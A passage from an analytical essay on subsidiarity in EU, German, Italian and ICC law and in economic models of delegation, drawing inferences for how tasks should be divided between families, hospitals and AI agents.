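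Another difficulty is the standard of review, meaning how closely a court examines another body's decision. Judging whether the Union would do better requires a forecast, often one that depends on economics and on how 27 administrations will behave. Judges are reluctant to replace the legislature's forecast with their own, so they look for an obvious error or check that the reasoning is coherent. Ćapeta quotes a fair summary of the dilemma, which is that light review leaves the principle without content, while close review requires the Court to decide a complicated socio-economic question about which level of government works best.

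In practice, the challenger also bears the burden of proof. The United Kingdom tried to place it on the legislature in 1996, and Hungary tried to do the same nearly thirty years later.

None of this proves that the Court has let bad laws through. A record of no annulments would also be compatible with a strict test that legislators usually passed. Many Union laws concern cross-border matters, for which Advocate General Juliane Kokott saw a strong presumption that Union action adds value, and a proposal with little support among the States may fail in the Council before any judge sees it. The Court's reasoning is better evidence of how strictly it applies the test than the number of annulments. In the working time case, no fact about working hours in Britain or anywhere else could have changed the answer.

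Panara partly defends the Court. He considers its scrutiny rigorous enough to show that the principle is justiciable, meaning that a court can decide cases by applying it, and he notes that courts in Germany and Italy have annulled laws under similar principles. In his view, challengers lose because they misunderstand the purpose of Article 5(3), which is to promote efficient government, so it lets the Union act whenever the Union would do better. A clause meant to protect autonomy would favour the lower level even where it performed somewhat worse.

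This is the performance reading of subsidiarity, and it fits the added-value test well. But it doesn't explain the light review, since a court that cared about efficiency would want to know whether the higher level was more efficient. In Panara's account of the working time case, the Court appears to abdicate its role as a constitutional court.

### The French National Assembly goes to court

The Lisbon Treaty let national parliaments bring their own subsidiarity cases, but none did for almost fifteen years. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), the French National Assembly was the first to do so. The French constitution lets 60 deputies start such a case, and this one came from a minority of the Assembly, Marine Le Pen and 87 other deputies. The French government forwarded the papers and noted that France itself was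 not suing.

The deputies wanted the Court to annul a 2024 regulation on asylum and migration. The regulation requires Member States to help other Member States under heavy migratory pressure, but lets each choose among taking in asylum applicants, paying, or sending staff and equipment. The deputies argued that the scheme threatened public order and national identity, cost too much, had not been shown to be useful, and dealt with a problem that the States could have managed better alone or together.

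Ćapeta advised the Court to hear only the last of these arguments. The claim that security belongs to the States concerns conferral, and the complaint about cost concerns proportionality. The treaty lets parliaments sue only over subsidiarity, so in her view the other arguments must be raised in a different kind of action. She acknowledges that a broader reading would have let parliamentary minorities contest aims that their own governments had approved in Brussels. A parliamentary minority and its government both belong to the lower level and can still disagree, as the patient and her daughter did.

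On the remaining argument, she proposed a middle course between light and heavy review. The Court should accept the legislature's conclusion if it is rational, but insist on a proper explanation, specific to the law in question, of why the Union needs to act. This requirement would make the institutions think about subsidiarity and give the judges reasoning to check.

This is a sensible proposal, but Ćapeta applied it leniently. She found the regulation's own paragraph on subsidiarity largely formulaic and turned to the documents behind it. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, though the European Parliament had. In its proposal, the Commission argued that individual States could not satisfactorily meet the need for a common approach to a common problem, which comes close to the circular argument she had just criticised. She gave a better reason, that the old rules did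 not share responsibility fairly and only the Union can oblige one State to relieve another.

She concluded in June 2026 that the Court should reject the claim, partly because the deputies had offered nothing concrete against the Union's reasons. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who then began their deliberations.

### Limits that the Court has enforced

The Court sometimes annuls Union laws for exceeding the Union's powers. On 11 November 2025 it ruled on Denmark's request to annul an entire directive on adequate minimum wages. The treaty gives the Union some power over working conditions, but Article 153(5) excludes pay and the right of association. According to *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the judges upheld most of the directive. They annulled a list of criteria that States with a statutory minimum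 wage had to consider when setting and updating it, and a rule that stopped automatically indexed wages from falling.

In *Case C-19/23* (2025), Denmark won part of its case before the Court of Justice of the European Union because Union law interfered directly in the setting of pay. The official notice of the judgment lists conferral, the treaty's exclusions and that interference as subjects, but not subsidiarity, so the case should not be counted as the first annulment on grounds of subsidiarity. Denmark did not have to show that it set wages better than the Union would, or even that it set them well.

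The Court enforced a fixed boundary, but it has never annulled a law under the comparative test. This difference makes sense because a judge can decide whether a list of wage criteria interferes with pay without making a forecast. That is some reason to use a fixed boundary instead of a comparative test to keep a powerful agent out, but with two qualifications.

A boundary on EU powers still needs interpreting, and the protection it gives depends on its wording. One treaty article excludes pay, but most of a directive on minimum wages survived because the Court objected only to direct interference. A year later, Poland relied on a different sort of boundary. The treaty gives each State a veto, by requiring unanimity in the Council, over environmental measures that are primarily fiscal or that significantly affect a State's choice of energy sources. Poland argued that seven climate and energy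 laws needed unanimity on these grounds. *Treibhausgasemissionen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that Poland lost all seven cases on 12 November 2026. The judges looked at each law's main aim and content, and refused to decide by its likely effects because assessing those in advance is speculative. None of the laws was mainly aimed at changing a State's energy supply. A boundary that depends on a measure's purpose has much the same weakness as the subsidiarity test, because the higher level states that purpose.

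The other qualification is that the Court has enforced a duty to produce evidence, which requires neither a fixed boundary nor a full comparison. In October 2024 it annulled a rule, added by the legislators during negotiations, that made haulage companies return their lorries to a base in their home State every eight weeks. The European Commission reports that the legislators could not produce the basic facts on which they had relied, so they could not show that they had examined whether the rule was proportionate. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the rule was proportionate. The case concerned proportionality, not subsidiarity, but the legislators lost for much the same failure that the United Kingdom had alleged unsuccessfully in 1996. Ćapeta's proposal would bring subsidiarity closer to this approach.

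These few judgments suggest, by inference, that limits on AI agents should describe acts. An outsider can check from a log whether an insurer's system followed the rule that it "may not order care that the patient has not authorised". If a hospital's agent "may act only if the family would do worse", checking compliance requires a forecast, which the organisation with the most data will usually supply. It would be easier to enforce a requirement that the agent record, before booking, what it knew about the family's attempts. But a fixed limit applies even when the agent closer to the patient has failed, so the patient may be left without help unless someone who is permitted to act also has a duty to do so.

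### Eight weeks and two votes

National parliaments can intervene much earlier, through the early warning mechanism. Once a draft law has reached them in all the official languages, a parliament has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, which is an objection explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each national parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two.

The parliaments of the 27 Member States have 54 votes in total. If objections account for a third of the votes (18), they trigger a "yellow card". A quarter is enough for proposals on police cooperation and criminal justice. The Commission must then review its proposal and may keep, change or withdraw it, but must give reasons. If objections to a proposal under the ordinary legislative procedure reach a majority of the votes, the card is "orange". If the Commission then persists, either the European Parliament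 or 55 per cent of the Council's members can stop the proposal. The parliaments had issued three yellow cards by the end of 2024 and have never issued an orange one.

The first, in May 2012, concerned a proposed regulation on the right to strike when a dispute affects companies operating across borders. Twelve chambers, holding 19 votes between them, objected. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity but withdrew it that September, saying it was unlikely to win enough support in the European Parliament and the Council.

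In 2013 national parliaments objected to a proposed European Public Prosecutor's Office, which would prosecute fraud against the Union's budget. Their 18 votes exceeded the lower threshold, which applied in this case, but the Commission kept its proposal unchanged. The member states could not agree unanimously, so in 2017 a group of them created the office for themselves. The states that objected most could stay out, which arguably protected their self-government better than the yellow card had.

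The third card, in 2016, came from chambers in 11 Member States, nearly all in central and eastern Europe. The Commission had proposed that companies pay workers they post to another State the same as local workers, and the chambers feared this would make their countries' companies less competitive. The Commission replied that posting is cross-border by nature and kept the proposal, which became law in 2018.

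The Commission gave way on one of the three cards, and said it did so for a reason other than the parliaments' objection. A card gets the parliaments an answer, but the Commission is judging an objection to its own proposal. This leaves unsolved the problem E-International Relations described, of who decides whether the reasons for moving a task upwards are good. The parliaments' objections have also become rarer, according to the Commission's yearly figures.

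| Year | Objections | Yellow card |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | |
| 2011 | 64 | |
| 2012 | 70 | Right to strike |
| 2013 | 84 | Public prosecutor |
| 2014 | 21 | |
| 2015 | 8 | |
| 2016 | 65 | Posted workers |
| 2017 | 52 | |
| 2018 | 37 | |
| 2019 | 0 | |
| 2020 | 9 | |
| 2021 | 16 | |
| 2022 | 32 | |
| 2023 | 22 | |
| 2024 | 14 | |

The number of objections varies partly because the Commission makes fewer proposals when one term of office ends and another begins, as happened in 2019 and 2024. That cannot explain all of the fall since 2013. The Commission observes that a number of parliaments have become more interested in influencing policy before a proposal exists, which would be a sensible response to a procedure that rarely changes anything afterwards.

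The 14 objections of 2024 concerned 11 proposals. The Swedish Riksdag sent six of the objections, and only 8 of the 39 parliaments and chambers sent any. One Swedish objection concerned a proposal on information services for river traffic. The Commission had a solid argument about scale there, since more than 75 per cent of inland navigation in the Union crosses a border.

The proposal that drew the most opposition would have set common rules for calculating the taxable income of large groups of companies. It attracted three objections worth six votes, one short of the seven at which the Commission has promised a collective reply and a third of the number required for a yellow card. All three argued that the Union had no competence in direct taxation. Strictly, that is an argument about conferral, and a court that followed Ćapeta would rule it inadmissible in a subsidiarity action. She notes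 that parliaments often stretch subsidiarity to cover such arguments, and that the Commission considers them anyway at the warning stage. The yearly totals are therefore a loose measure of how often parliaments think the Union is acting at the wrong level.

Silence also counts as consent under the procedure. A parliament that is busy, short of staff or controlled by a government that favours the proposal adds nothing to the count of objections, whatever its members think about subsidiarity. Similarly, if a hospital gave families until four o'clock to object to a booking, very few would probably do so.

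At the end of 2024 the conference of parliamentary committees on Union affairs recommended lowering the threshold for a yellow card. The Commission opposes this and says it would require changing the treaties, as Agence Europe reported in *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. A lower threshold might not achieve much by itself. No proposal attracted more than six votes in 2024, so even halving the threshold to nine would not have triggered a card that year.

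## Courts that have applied stricter tests

Article 72(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, is much like Article 5(3), and until 1994 German judges applied it about as leniently as the Court of Justice has applied the European clause. It covers fields where both the federation and the federal states, called Länder (singular Land), may legislate. In its original form, it allowed a federal law where individual Länder could not regulate a matter effectively, where one Land's rules might harm the others, or where legal and economic unity required it. Rau explains in *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism* that most scholars thought only politicians could judge whether these conditions were met. The Federal Constitutional Court largely agreed. It checked only whether the federal legislature had abused its discretion, and no federal law ever failed the test.

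Parliament rewrote the clause in 1994, after some twenty years of calls to amend it. The federation could now legislate only "if and to the extent that" federal rules were necessary to establish equal living conditions throughout the country, or to maintain legal or economic unity in the national interest. The amendment also allowed each Land's government and parliament to sue, as well as the Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which the Land governments vote. In *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance*, Granat treats the new clause as a prototype of subsidiarity in constitutional law, because the federation must show a specific need before it acts.

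### A training course for nurses

The Constitutional Court first applied the new test to a law on geriatric nursing. Fewer Germans were applying to become geriatric nurses while the number of old people grew, and each Land trained its nurses differently. In 2000 the federal parliament set up a single training course for the whole country. Bavaria sued, arguing among other things that differences between the Länder are normal in a federation and cannot justify a federal law by themselves. The court stopped the law from taking effect while it considered the case, because it thought a delay would do less harm than letting the law take effect and later striking it down.

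In October 2002 the judges ruled that a court could apply the clause, although some commentators still considered its terms too vague. They reasoned that the new right to sue would have no effect if the legislature could decide for itself whether a federal law was necessary. They would therefore examine the facts themselves, without being bound by the legislature's findings. They allowed the legislature some leeway on forecasts but would check how it had made them. A factual mistake would not invalidate a law if other considerations could still justify it.

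The Court upheld most of the nursing law. It rejected the government's argument about equal living conditions and relied on economic unity instead, partly because the people who drafted the 1994 clause had feared fragmented professional training. It struck down the rules on nursing assistants because no listed federal power covered that occupation.

Rau welcomed the strict test but doubted that the Court had made it precise. He thought the Court had replaced vague terms with other vague terms, such as "considerable disadvantages for the entire economy", and might have been wiser just to check the evidence. He was also slightly disappointed that the Court had upheld the first law it reviewed strictly. Both concerns were reasonable in 2003. The later cases fully resolve the second and partly resolve the first, because the Court kept using its vague terms but required evidence that they applied.

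### Three laws that failed

Would-be professors in Germany traditionally wrote a second thesis, the habilitation, which could take many years. A federal law of 2002 made a new post, the junior professorship, the normal route to a chair and was intended to make the habilitation unnecessary. Bavaria, Saxony and Thuringia sued, and in July 2004 the Constitutional Court declared the whole law void by five votes to three. As Adamski (2004) reports in *Hochschulrahmengesetz verfassungswidrig*, the main reason was that the federation could set only a framework for universities, and this law left the Länder almost nothing to decide about how people became professors. The law also failed under Article 72(2), since the judges held that a federal law would be necessary for equal living conditions or legal unity only if the differences between Land laws themselves created a danger. Experts had testified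 that the reform could reach its aims without uniform federal rules.

The three dissenting judges thought the majority had misread the clause, which in their view governs whether the federation may regulate a matter, not how. They thought the Court should have considered whether Germany needed uniform rules on access to professorships, which they believed it did, and left the federal parliament to choose between habilitation and junior professorship. Defining the need as uniform rules would have introduced the defect that Davies found in the European test. The majority avoided that defect by testing the particular change the federation wanted to make, but this involved judges more deeply in university policy.

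The ruling also had practical drawbacks. *Juniorprofessur stärkt Forschungsstandort Deutschland* (2004), a statement from the economic research institute DIW Berlin, argued that a national scheme would have had distinct advantages for the economy. Some universities had already appointed junior professors under the law that the Court voided. Anyone who reads subsidiarity as a rule about performance should count this as a loss. But Article 72(2) required the federation to show that its law was necessary, and showing that it had advantages was not enough.

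The German case on tuition fees is the most instructive because the federal government presented figures and still lost. A second law of 2002 banned fees for a first degree, and six Länder challenged it. The federal government argued that fees deter students. It cited Austria, where total enrolment fell by 20 per cent and the number of new students by almost 16 per cent when a fee of 363 euros a semester was introduced in 2001. The Länder answered that the number of new students had nearly recovered within two years. The government also feared that students would leave Länder that charged fees and overcrowd universities in those that did not.

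In January 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court (2005) left the educational argument aside because it did not show that residents of some Länder would end up at an unacceptable disadvantage. There was one piece of evidence that fees could cause students to move between Länder. After Hesse began charging students who took too long over their degrees, about 1,400 students moved to the University of Mainz, in a neighbouring Land, up from 200 to 250 previously. The Court was not persuaded that this would happen everywhere, because students avoiding that particular charge had unusual motives, Mainz is within easy reach of Hesse's universities, and overcrowding would deter later students. It also reasoned that fees of around 500 euros a semester mattered less than differences in the cost of living. The Court agreed with the government that an exodus could not be ruled out, but held that this was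 not enough because no such development was concretely taking shape.

Even a large migration of students would not have been enough to justify federal law. A Land that attracted too many students could restrict admissions or take other measures, and its own elected bodies should decide whether to do so. Federal law becomes necessary only where the Länder cannot cope with the foreseeable harm by themselves, or could cope only through rules agreed with one another. The second condition matches Ćapeta's reading of the European test. Under both tests, a daughter, a neighbour and a town care office who can manage only together would not count as able. But Granat adds that the federation has no duty to step in, so the Länder remain free to coordinate their laws instead. By analogy, the hospital's agent should give the three time to agree before it takes over.

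The same law obliged every Land to set up official student unions at its universities. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had none, and nobody could point to any tangible harm as a result. Where lower units already differ, a court can easily get strong evidence by checking whether anything has gone wrong in those without the proposed measure. The Court also limited its ruling to what was known at the time, so the federation could have tried again with better proof. Some Länder then introduced general fees. Bavaria did so by a law of May 2006, according to a ruling of its constitutional court, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs*.

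From 2013 the federation paid parents a childcare allowance, eventually 150 euros a month, if they did not use publicly funded day care for a child between about one and three years old. The benefit was popular, with a take-up rate of 73 per cent according to The Irish Times' *German court strikes down €150 home childcare allowance*, which calls it a pet project of the Christian Social Union, the Bavarian party in the federal coalition. Hamburg sued, and in July 2015 the judges unanimously declared the allowance void.

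The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *No federal legislative competence for child care allowance* (2015) explains why none of three grounds justified the federal law. Equal living conditions could justify a federal law only if conditions in the Länder had diverged so drastically that they endangered the country's social structure, or were evidently about to. Only three Länder paid a similar benefit, and parents elsewhere were not significantly worse off. The federal payment also could not have equalised conditions, because parents in those three Länder could draw both benefits. For the same reason, legal unity did not justify the law. Nor did economic unity, because an allowance of 150 euros a month could not influence whether parents interrupt their work nearly as much as another federal benefit, which replaces 67 per cent of a parent's earlier income.

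The government also argued that the allowance was part of a general plan for small children, together with the expansion of day care, which had a sound federal basis. The judges replied that each benefit must pass the test by itself unless the measures are objectively inseparable. Day care would be just as effective without the allowance. If the legislature could gain a power by linking one measure to another, it would control the conditions meant to restrain it.

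This rule would limit the kind of expansion the Union achieved in the menthol case, but it does not prevent all expansion. In the nursing case, the Constitutional Court let the federation regulate the social side of a nurse's work because the federation could not sensibly regulate the medical side alone. This suggests that on the ward, the hospital's agent could claim home care along with transport only if the transport would be useless without home care.

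### What the Länder traded in 2006

By 2004 the federation had good reason to dislike Article 72(2). Rau had pointed out that even amendments to old federal laws, including the Civil Code and the Criminal Code, would have to pass the strict test. A commission on reforming the federal system broke up in December 2004, five months after the ruling on junior professorships. Gunlicks, in *German Federalism Reform*, names the roles of the federation and the Länder in higher education as the main sticking point. *Partikulardifferenz statt Bundesstaat* (2005), an article from the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, accused the Court of marching quickly into a different republic.

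The reform succeeded at the second attempt and took effect in September 2006. It limited the necessity test to a list of fields, including public welfare, the residence of foreign nationals and much of economic law. In other fields, such as civil and criminal law, the federation no longer had to show that a federal law was needed. Granat attributes this change to the rulings in which the Court had struck down federal laws. The childcare allowance could still fail the test nine years later because public welfare had stayed on the list.

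The German case is only weak evidence that a court which enforces subsidiarity strictly will soon lose the power to do so, because the Länder agreed to the change and received something in return. Their governments had to agree because amending the Basic Law takes two thirds of the votes in both chambers. The Bundestag's *Stage 1 of the federalism reform* lists powers that went to the Länder, including social housing, the pay and pensions of their own civil servants, prisons and shop-opening hours. In exchange, fewer federal laws needed the Bundesrat's consent. The Länder also gave up a general argument that they had begun to win in court, but the powers they gained were specific and did not depend on winning such arguments. Burkhart (2009), in *Reforming Federalism in Germany*, judges that the whole compromise will bring only incremental change.

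Strict review therefore caused political difficulties, but the side it protected could veto proposed ways of resolving them. With AI agents, the protected side would usually have no such veto. A company that finds a rule on its agent inconvenient can presumably rewrite it in an afternoon, so a strict test would give families little protection unless someone who represents them must consent to changes in the rule.

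### Agreement and single functions in Italy

Since a 2001 reform, Article 118 of Italy's constitution has given administrative tasks to the municipalities first, but allows provinces, regions or the State to take them over where they need uniform handling. Separate lists divide legislative powers by subject. After the reform, the government passed a law on major public works such as railways and motorways, many of which affected the regions' powers, and several regions challenged it in the Constitutional Court.

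In judgment 303 of 2003, the Italian Court held that subsidiarity could justify moving a task up to the State, along with the power to legislate on it, even in a field on the regions' list. But the State's assessment of the public interest had to be proportionate and withstand strict review of its reasonableness, and the State had to reach an agreement with the region concerned. Martinico's *Dating Cinderella* presents this link between subsidiarity and sincere cooperation as the Italian Court's contribution, and recommends it to the Court of Justice.

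Requiring an agreement greatly reduces how much judges have to predict. If a region, which knows its own situation, has accepted that the State would build a railway better, the judges do not have to estimate this themselves. But a region can refuse out of stubbornness, or agree because it needs the State's money for something else. Consent is informative only if the party giving it is in a position to refuse. The same would be true of a patient who needs her bed at home ready by Friday.

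Judgment 192 of 2024 dealt with transfers in the other direction, from the State to the regions. Four regions had challenged a law of that year that set out how regions could ask the State for additional powers. The Court upheld the law as a whole but struck down important parts of it. It held that the State could transfer only specific functions, not entire subject areas, and that subsidiarity had to justify the transfer of each function in light of the requesting region's situation. For some fields, such as energy and the large transport networks, the Court thought a justification would be hard to find. Martinico had earlier compared subsidiarity to an elevator. On the Court's reading, moving a function down requires a justification just as moving it up does, and a region's being closer to the citizen is not enough by itself.

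This is hard to reconcile with a presumption in favour of the local unit, but less so if the presumption favours whoever would act under the existing rules. The daughter who has always arranged her mother's care would then keep doing so unless somebody justified a change, but a family that wanted to take over wound dressing from a trained nurse would have to explain why.

### When nobody puts anyone on trial

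The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, calls the court's relation to national courts complementarity rather than subsidiarity, but the structure is close to an insufficiency test. Under Article 17, the ICC may not take a case that a state is investigating or prosecuting unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. A state is unwilling if, for instance, it stages proceedings to shield the suspect, and unable if its justice system has collapsed or become so unavailable that the state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence.

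Article 17 has no added-value test. A national court keeps a case that it is genuinely pursuing even if the ICC would conduct a better trial. The ICC's Appeals Chamber explained in 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, that if no state is acting, the case may go ahead without proof that a state was unwilling or unable.

Kenya tested the rule in 2011. More than a thousand people had died in the violence after its election of December 2007, and the ICC had summoned six prominent suspects. Kenya asked for the cases back, pointing to a new constitution and reformed courts and promising that its investigations would reach the people at the top. The Appeals Chamber refused in August 2011. It held that a state challenging a case must prove, with specific evidence, that it is already investigating the same people for substantially the same conduct. Kenya had offered evidence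 only that it would be able to investigate.

None of the six was convicted. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, by then Kenya's president, in December 2014, and the judges ended the case against William Ruto, his deputy, in April 2016. The prosecution complained of interference with witnesses and poor cooperation from the Kenyan government. A rule that lets the higher level act whenever the lower one is idle does not guarantee that the higher level can act effectively, particularly when it depends on the lower one for evidence.

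The two Libyan cases are the better comparison because they had so much in common. The ICC wanted Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of the fallen ruler, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, the ruler's former intelligence chief, for crimes during the 2011 uprising. Libya's new government wanted to try both men at home. The same chamber decided Libya's two challenges within five months of each other in 2013, and both times required Libya to prove its claim.

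Libya lost the Gaddafi case in May. Its evidence covered only scattered parts of the accusations, so the judges could not tell whether Libya was investigating the same case. They also found Libya unable to carry out the proceedings. A militia in the town of Zintan was holding Gaddafi and would not hand him over, the government had trouble securing witnesses, and he had no lawyer. In October Libya won the Al-Senussi case. The government held Al-Senussi in Tripoli, and it had supplied witness statements and documents that covered the ICC's accusations much more fully. He had no lawyer either, but the judges did not think this had yet made a trial impossible. The Appeals Chamber upheld both results in 2014. In Gaddafi's case it relied on the gaps in the evidence and did not need to decide whether Libya was unable to carry out the proceedings.

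So a state can be able to carry out proceedings in one case but not in another, even in the same year and with the same courts. The ICC can allow for this because it decides individual cases, whereas the Court of Justice was reviewing a general law in Estonia's challenge.

Article 17 protects the state's role much better than it protects the accused. The Appeals Chamber held that unfair treatment of a suspect makes a state "unwilling" only if it is so bad that the proceedings can no longer deliver any genuine form of justice. In July 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced both men to death, Gaddafi in his absence, after a trial that the United Nations human rights office said did not meet international standards. This outcome is another reason to set a minimum standard first, as in the hospital case.

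### Features that made the tests workable

The German federation had to justify stepping in, while Kenya and Libya had to justify keeping the ICC out. This difference makes sense because each system was built to prevent a different mistake. German law puts the burden on the federation because too many federal laws displace the Länder. The ICC's founders feared that nobody would try the worst crimes, and a state could prolong that failure indefinitely if it only had to assert that it was investigating. Both mistakes are possible when choosing between people and AI agents, even on the same day. The burden could therefore start with the more distant agent and move to the closer one if a deadline passes without any sign of activity. A family should be able to meet it with far less evidence than a state must give the ICC, such as a note of two phone calls.

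The last column of the table is inference throughout. None of these courts was dealing with AI agents.

| Design feature | How courts used it | Inference for a human or AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The German federation had to show a need to act. A state before the ICC had to show that it was already acting. | A hospital's AI agent would have to justify taking over from a daughter who had started, but a daughter who had been silent past the deadline would have to show that she had begun. |
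| Evidence required | German judges wanted signs that harm was taking shape. ICC judges wanted proof about the same suspect and conduct. | An agent could take over because this patient's carer had cancelled, but not because families often fail. |
| Listed grounds | Article 72(2) names equal living conditions, legal unity and economic unity. Article 17 names unwillingness and inability. | An agent could step in only for a reason on a list written beforehand, so being faster or cheaper would not count unless the list included it. |
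| One task at a time | Germany tested each benefit separately, and Italy requires a reason for each function. | Permission to arrange transport would not extend to choosing a carer. |
| Rule for inaction | The ICC may proceed if no state is investigating, without proof that any state is unable. | If nobody had begun by a fixed hour, the next person or AI agent in line could act at once, without first proving that the others were incapable. |

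## Mathematical models of who should decide

German judges decided whether the Länder could cope with a problem, but they never had to say how much worse local action could be before the federation stepped in. Economists and computer scientists have written such comparisons as equations, which forces them to state assumptions that a court can leave vague. Four of their models are useful here. Some of the authors had only governments and firms in mind, so applying their models to AI agents is an inference unless a later author has done it. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

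### Towns with different needs

For his decentralisation theorem, set out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates compared a central government that provides the same amount of a public service everywhere with local governments that each choose their own amount. He assumed that the central government cannot provide the service more cheaply, and that each town's service benefits only its own residents. Local choice is then at least as good as any uniform level, and better if needs differ between towns. If the benefits spill over to neighbours, a town that counts only its own residents will provide too little, and the better arrangement depends on whether this shortfall does more harm than uniformity.

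Suppose two towns, A and B, pay for home help. Allowing for cost, the best level for A's own residents is 4 hours a week for each frail person, and for B's it is 10. A town that provides d hours more or less than its own residents' best level loses d²/2 points. Each hour also frees beds in a hospital the towns share, which is worth s points to the other town, so the best levels for the two towns together are 4 + s hours in A and 10 + s in B.

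If the towns choose for themselves, they stay at 4 and 10 hours. Each is s hours short, and together they lose s² points. The centre takes the hospital into account but has to set a single level, 7 + s, which is three hours too many for A and three too few for B. Each town then loses 4.5 points, or 9 in total. Local choice is therefore better as long as an hour of help is worth less than 3 points to the neighbouring town. Local choice loses 1 point if the hour is worth 1 point and 16 if it is worth 4, compared with 9 for the centre in either case. If the towns needed 2 and 12 hours instead, the break-even point would rise to 5 points.

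Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central decision-making. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, showed that they can narrow the welfare gap between central and local decisions because of differences in how much each would spend.

For AI agents, the most important assumption is that the centre must treat everyone alike. Oates thought local governments had the advantage because they probably know more about local preferences and costs than a central agency does. Later economists let the centre give each district a different amount, and a capable AI agent could make that realistic. If the hospital's agent knew the needs in both towns, it could set 4 + s and 10 + s and lose nothing. Local choice would then never be better, and would be worse if there was any spillover. So the theorem supports local choice only while the centre is badly informed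 or unable to tailor what it does. It also assumes that the centre wants what is best for the towns, which sets aside Davies's objection about who chooses the aim.

### Passing up the hard cases

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled a single organisation in which workers solve common problems and pass the harder ones to people who know more. This escalation looks much like the insufficiency test, since the expert acts only when the worker cannot. Garicano justifies it on the grounds that the expert's time is scarce.

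Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of the model. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A worker with knowledge z solves all the problems easier than z, which is a share z of the total, and asks an expert about the rest. Each request takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on one problem, whether or not the expert knows the answer. One expert can therefore support

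n = 1 / (h × (1 − z)) workers.

If care coordinators can each settle 80 per cent of cases, and an expert answers a request in a quarter of the time a coordinator spends on a case, one expert can support 20 coordinators. In the time each coordinator handles one case, the 20 of them pass up four requests, which is as many as the expert can answer. If the expert can settle 95 per cent of cases, the team settles 19 out of 20, whereas the same 21 people working separately would settle about 17 out of 21. If the coordinators could settle only 60 per cent, the expert could support just ten of them. The number of people an expert can support therefore depends heavily on how much those people know.

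Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. They assume computing power is so plentiful that human time is the scarce resource. Some AI agents must then work alone, so the rent for an AI agent equals what it would produce alone. An expert with knowledge 0.95 could supervise 20 AI workers with knowledge 0.8. The group would produce 19 units and the AI workers would cost 16, leaving the expert 3 units, compared with 0.95 for working alone. AI could also be the expert. Ten people with knowledge 0.6 and an AI expert with knowledge 0.95 would produce 9.5 units. After paying 0.95 for the AI, each person would have 0.855 units, compared with 0.6 for working alone.

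Who gains depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the people who were workers before AI, some of them move up to handling exceptions. Those who remain workers become less productive, because the best experts supervise AI agents and less knowledgeable people answer the workers' questions. If the AI knows as much as the people who were experts before AI, some of them move down to routine work, while the least knowledgeable people gain from cheap expert help. In both cases, the most knowledgeable people gain, and anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI loses.

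Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that may only give advice. The least knowledgeable people tend to benefit most from this restriction, but total output is lower than when AI agents may also do the work. In effect, the restriction reserves routine work for people, and the model can be used to calculate how much output is lost as a result.

These results assume more work is available than people and AI agents can do together. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs let computing power exceed the available work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and only people who can solve problems it cannot still have a role. In this model, the worker tried each problem first because her time was cheaper than the expert's, not because she had a claim to the easy cases.

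Knowledge is also assumed to lie on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything a worker can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) uses two dimensions instead, so that neither the human nor the AI has to rank above the other, and shows that together they can then solve some problems that neither could solve alone. This is closer to the ward example, where the daughter knows which carers her mother will let into the flat and the hospital's agent knows which agencies miss visits. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) is simpler. It gives a risk-adjusted cost condition for preferring an AI agent on a given task, but leaves out the passing of exceptional problems to experts.

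### Authority and the effort to find out

Garicano's model assumes that workers want the same thing as their experts and that workers' knowledge does not depend on who has the last word. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop both assumptions. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior who knows nothing about the options will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority. By inference, a discharge manager who must approve forty of an AI agent's bookings and has time to look into only three has formal authority over all forty but real authority over at most three.

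The options in their model look alike until somebody investigates them. The superior learns what each option is worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability only by working harder. The two may prefer different options. The subordinate gets a benefit b from his own favourite but only a share β of b from the superior's, while the superior gets B from her own favourite and a share α of B from the subordinate's.

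When the superior has formal authority, the subordinate's findings matter only if she has learned nothing, so learning the options is worth (1 − E) × b to him, where E is her chance of being informed. When he has formal authority, it is worth (1 − βE) × b, which is higher if β is below 1. A better-informed superior overrules more often, so the subordinate investigates less. Let b be 1, β be 0.5 and the cost of effort e be e²/2, so that his effort equals the value of learning to him. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his effort falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under her authority, but only from 0.9 to 0.7 if she has delegated the decision to him.

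A superior who delegates loses control, so Aghion and Tirole also look at what each side would lose if the other got its way. They conclude that an organisation should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the subordinate and little to the superior. By analogy, the patient should keep the choice of who washes her, since with a second-best carer the hospital might lose 2 points and she might lose 40. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's will withhold information that would help the superior overrule him. Similarly, the daughter might tell the hospital's agent less about her plans if it could cancel them.

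Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to AI. An AI system now does the superior's research. With probability E it identifies the option the superior would prefer, and this takes no effort. The human subordinate still has to work to learn the options. The superior's expected payoff is

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α] if the AI decides, and

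B × [e × α + (1 − e) × E] if the person decides.

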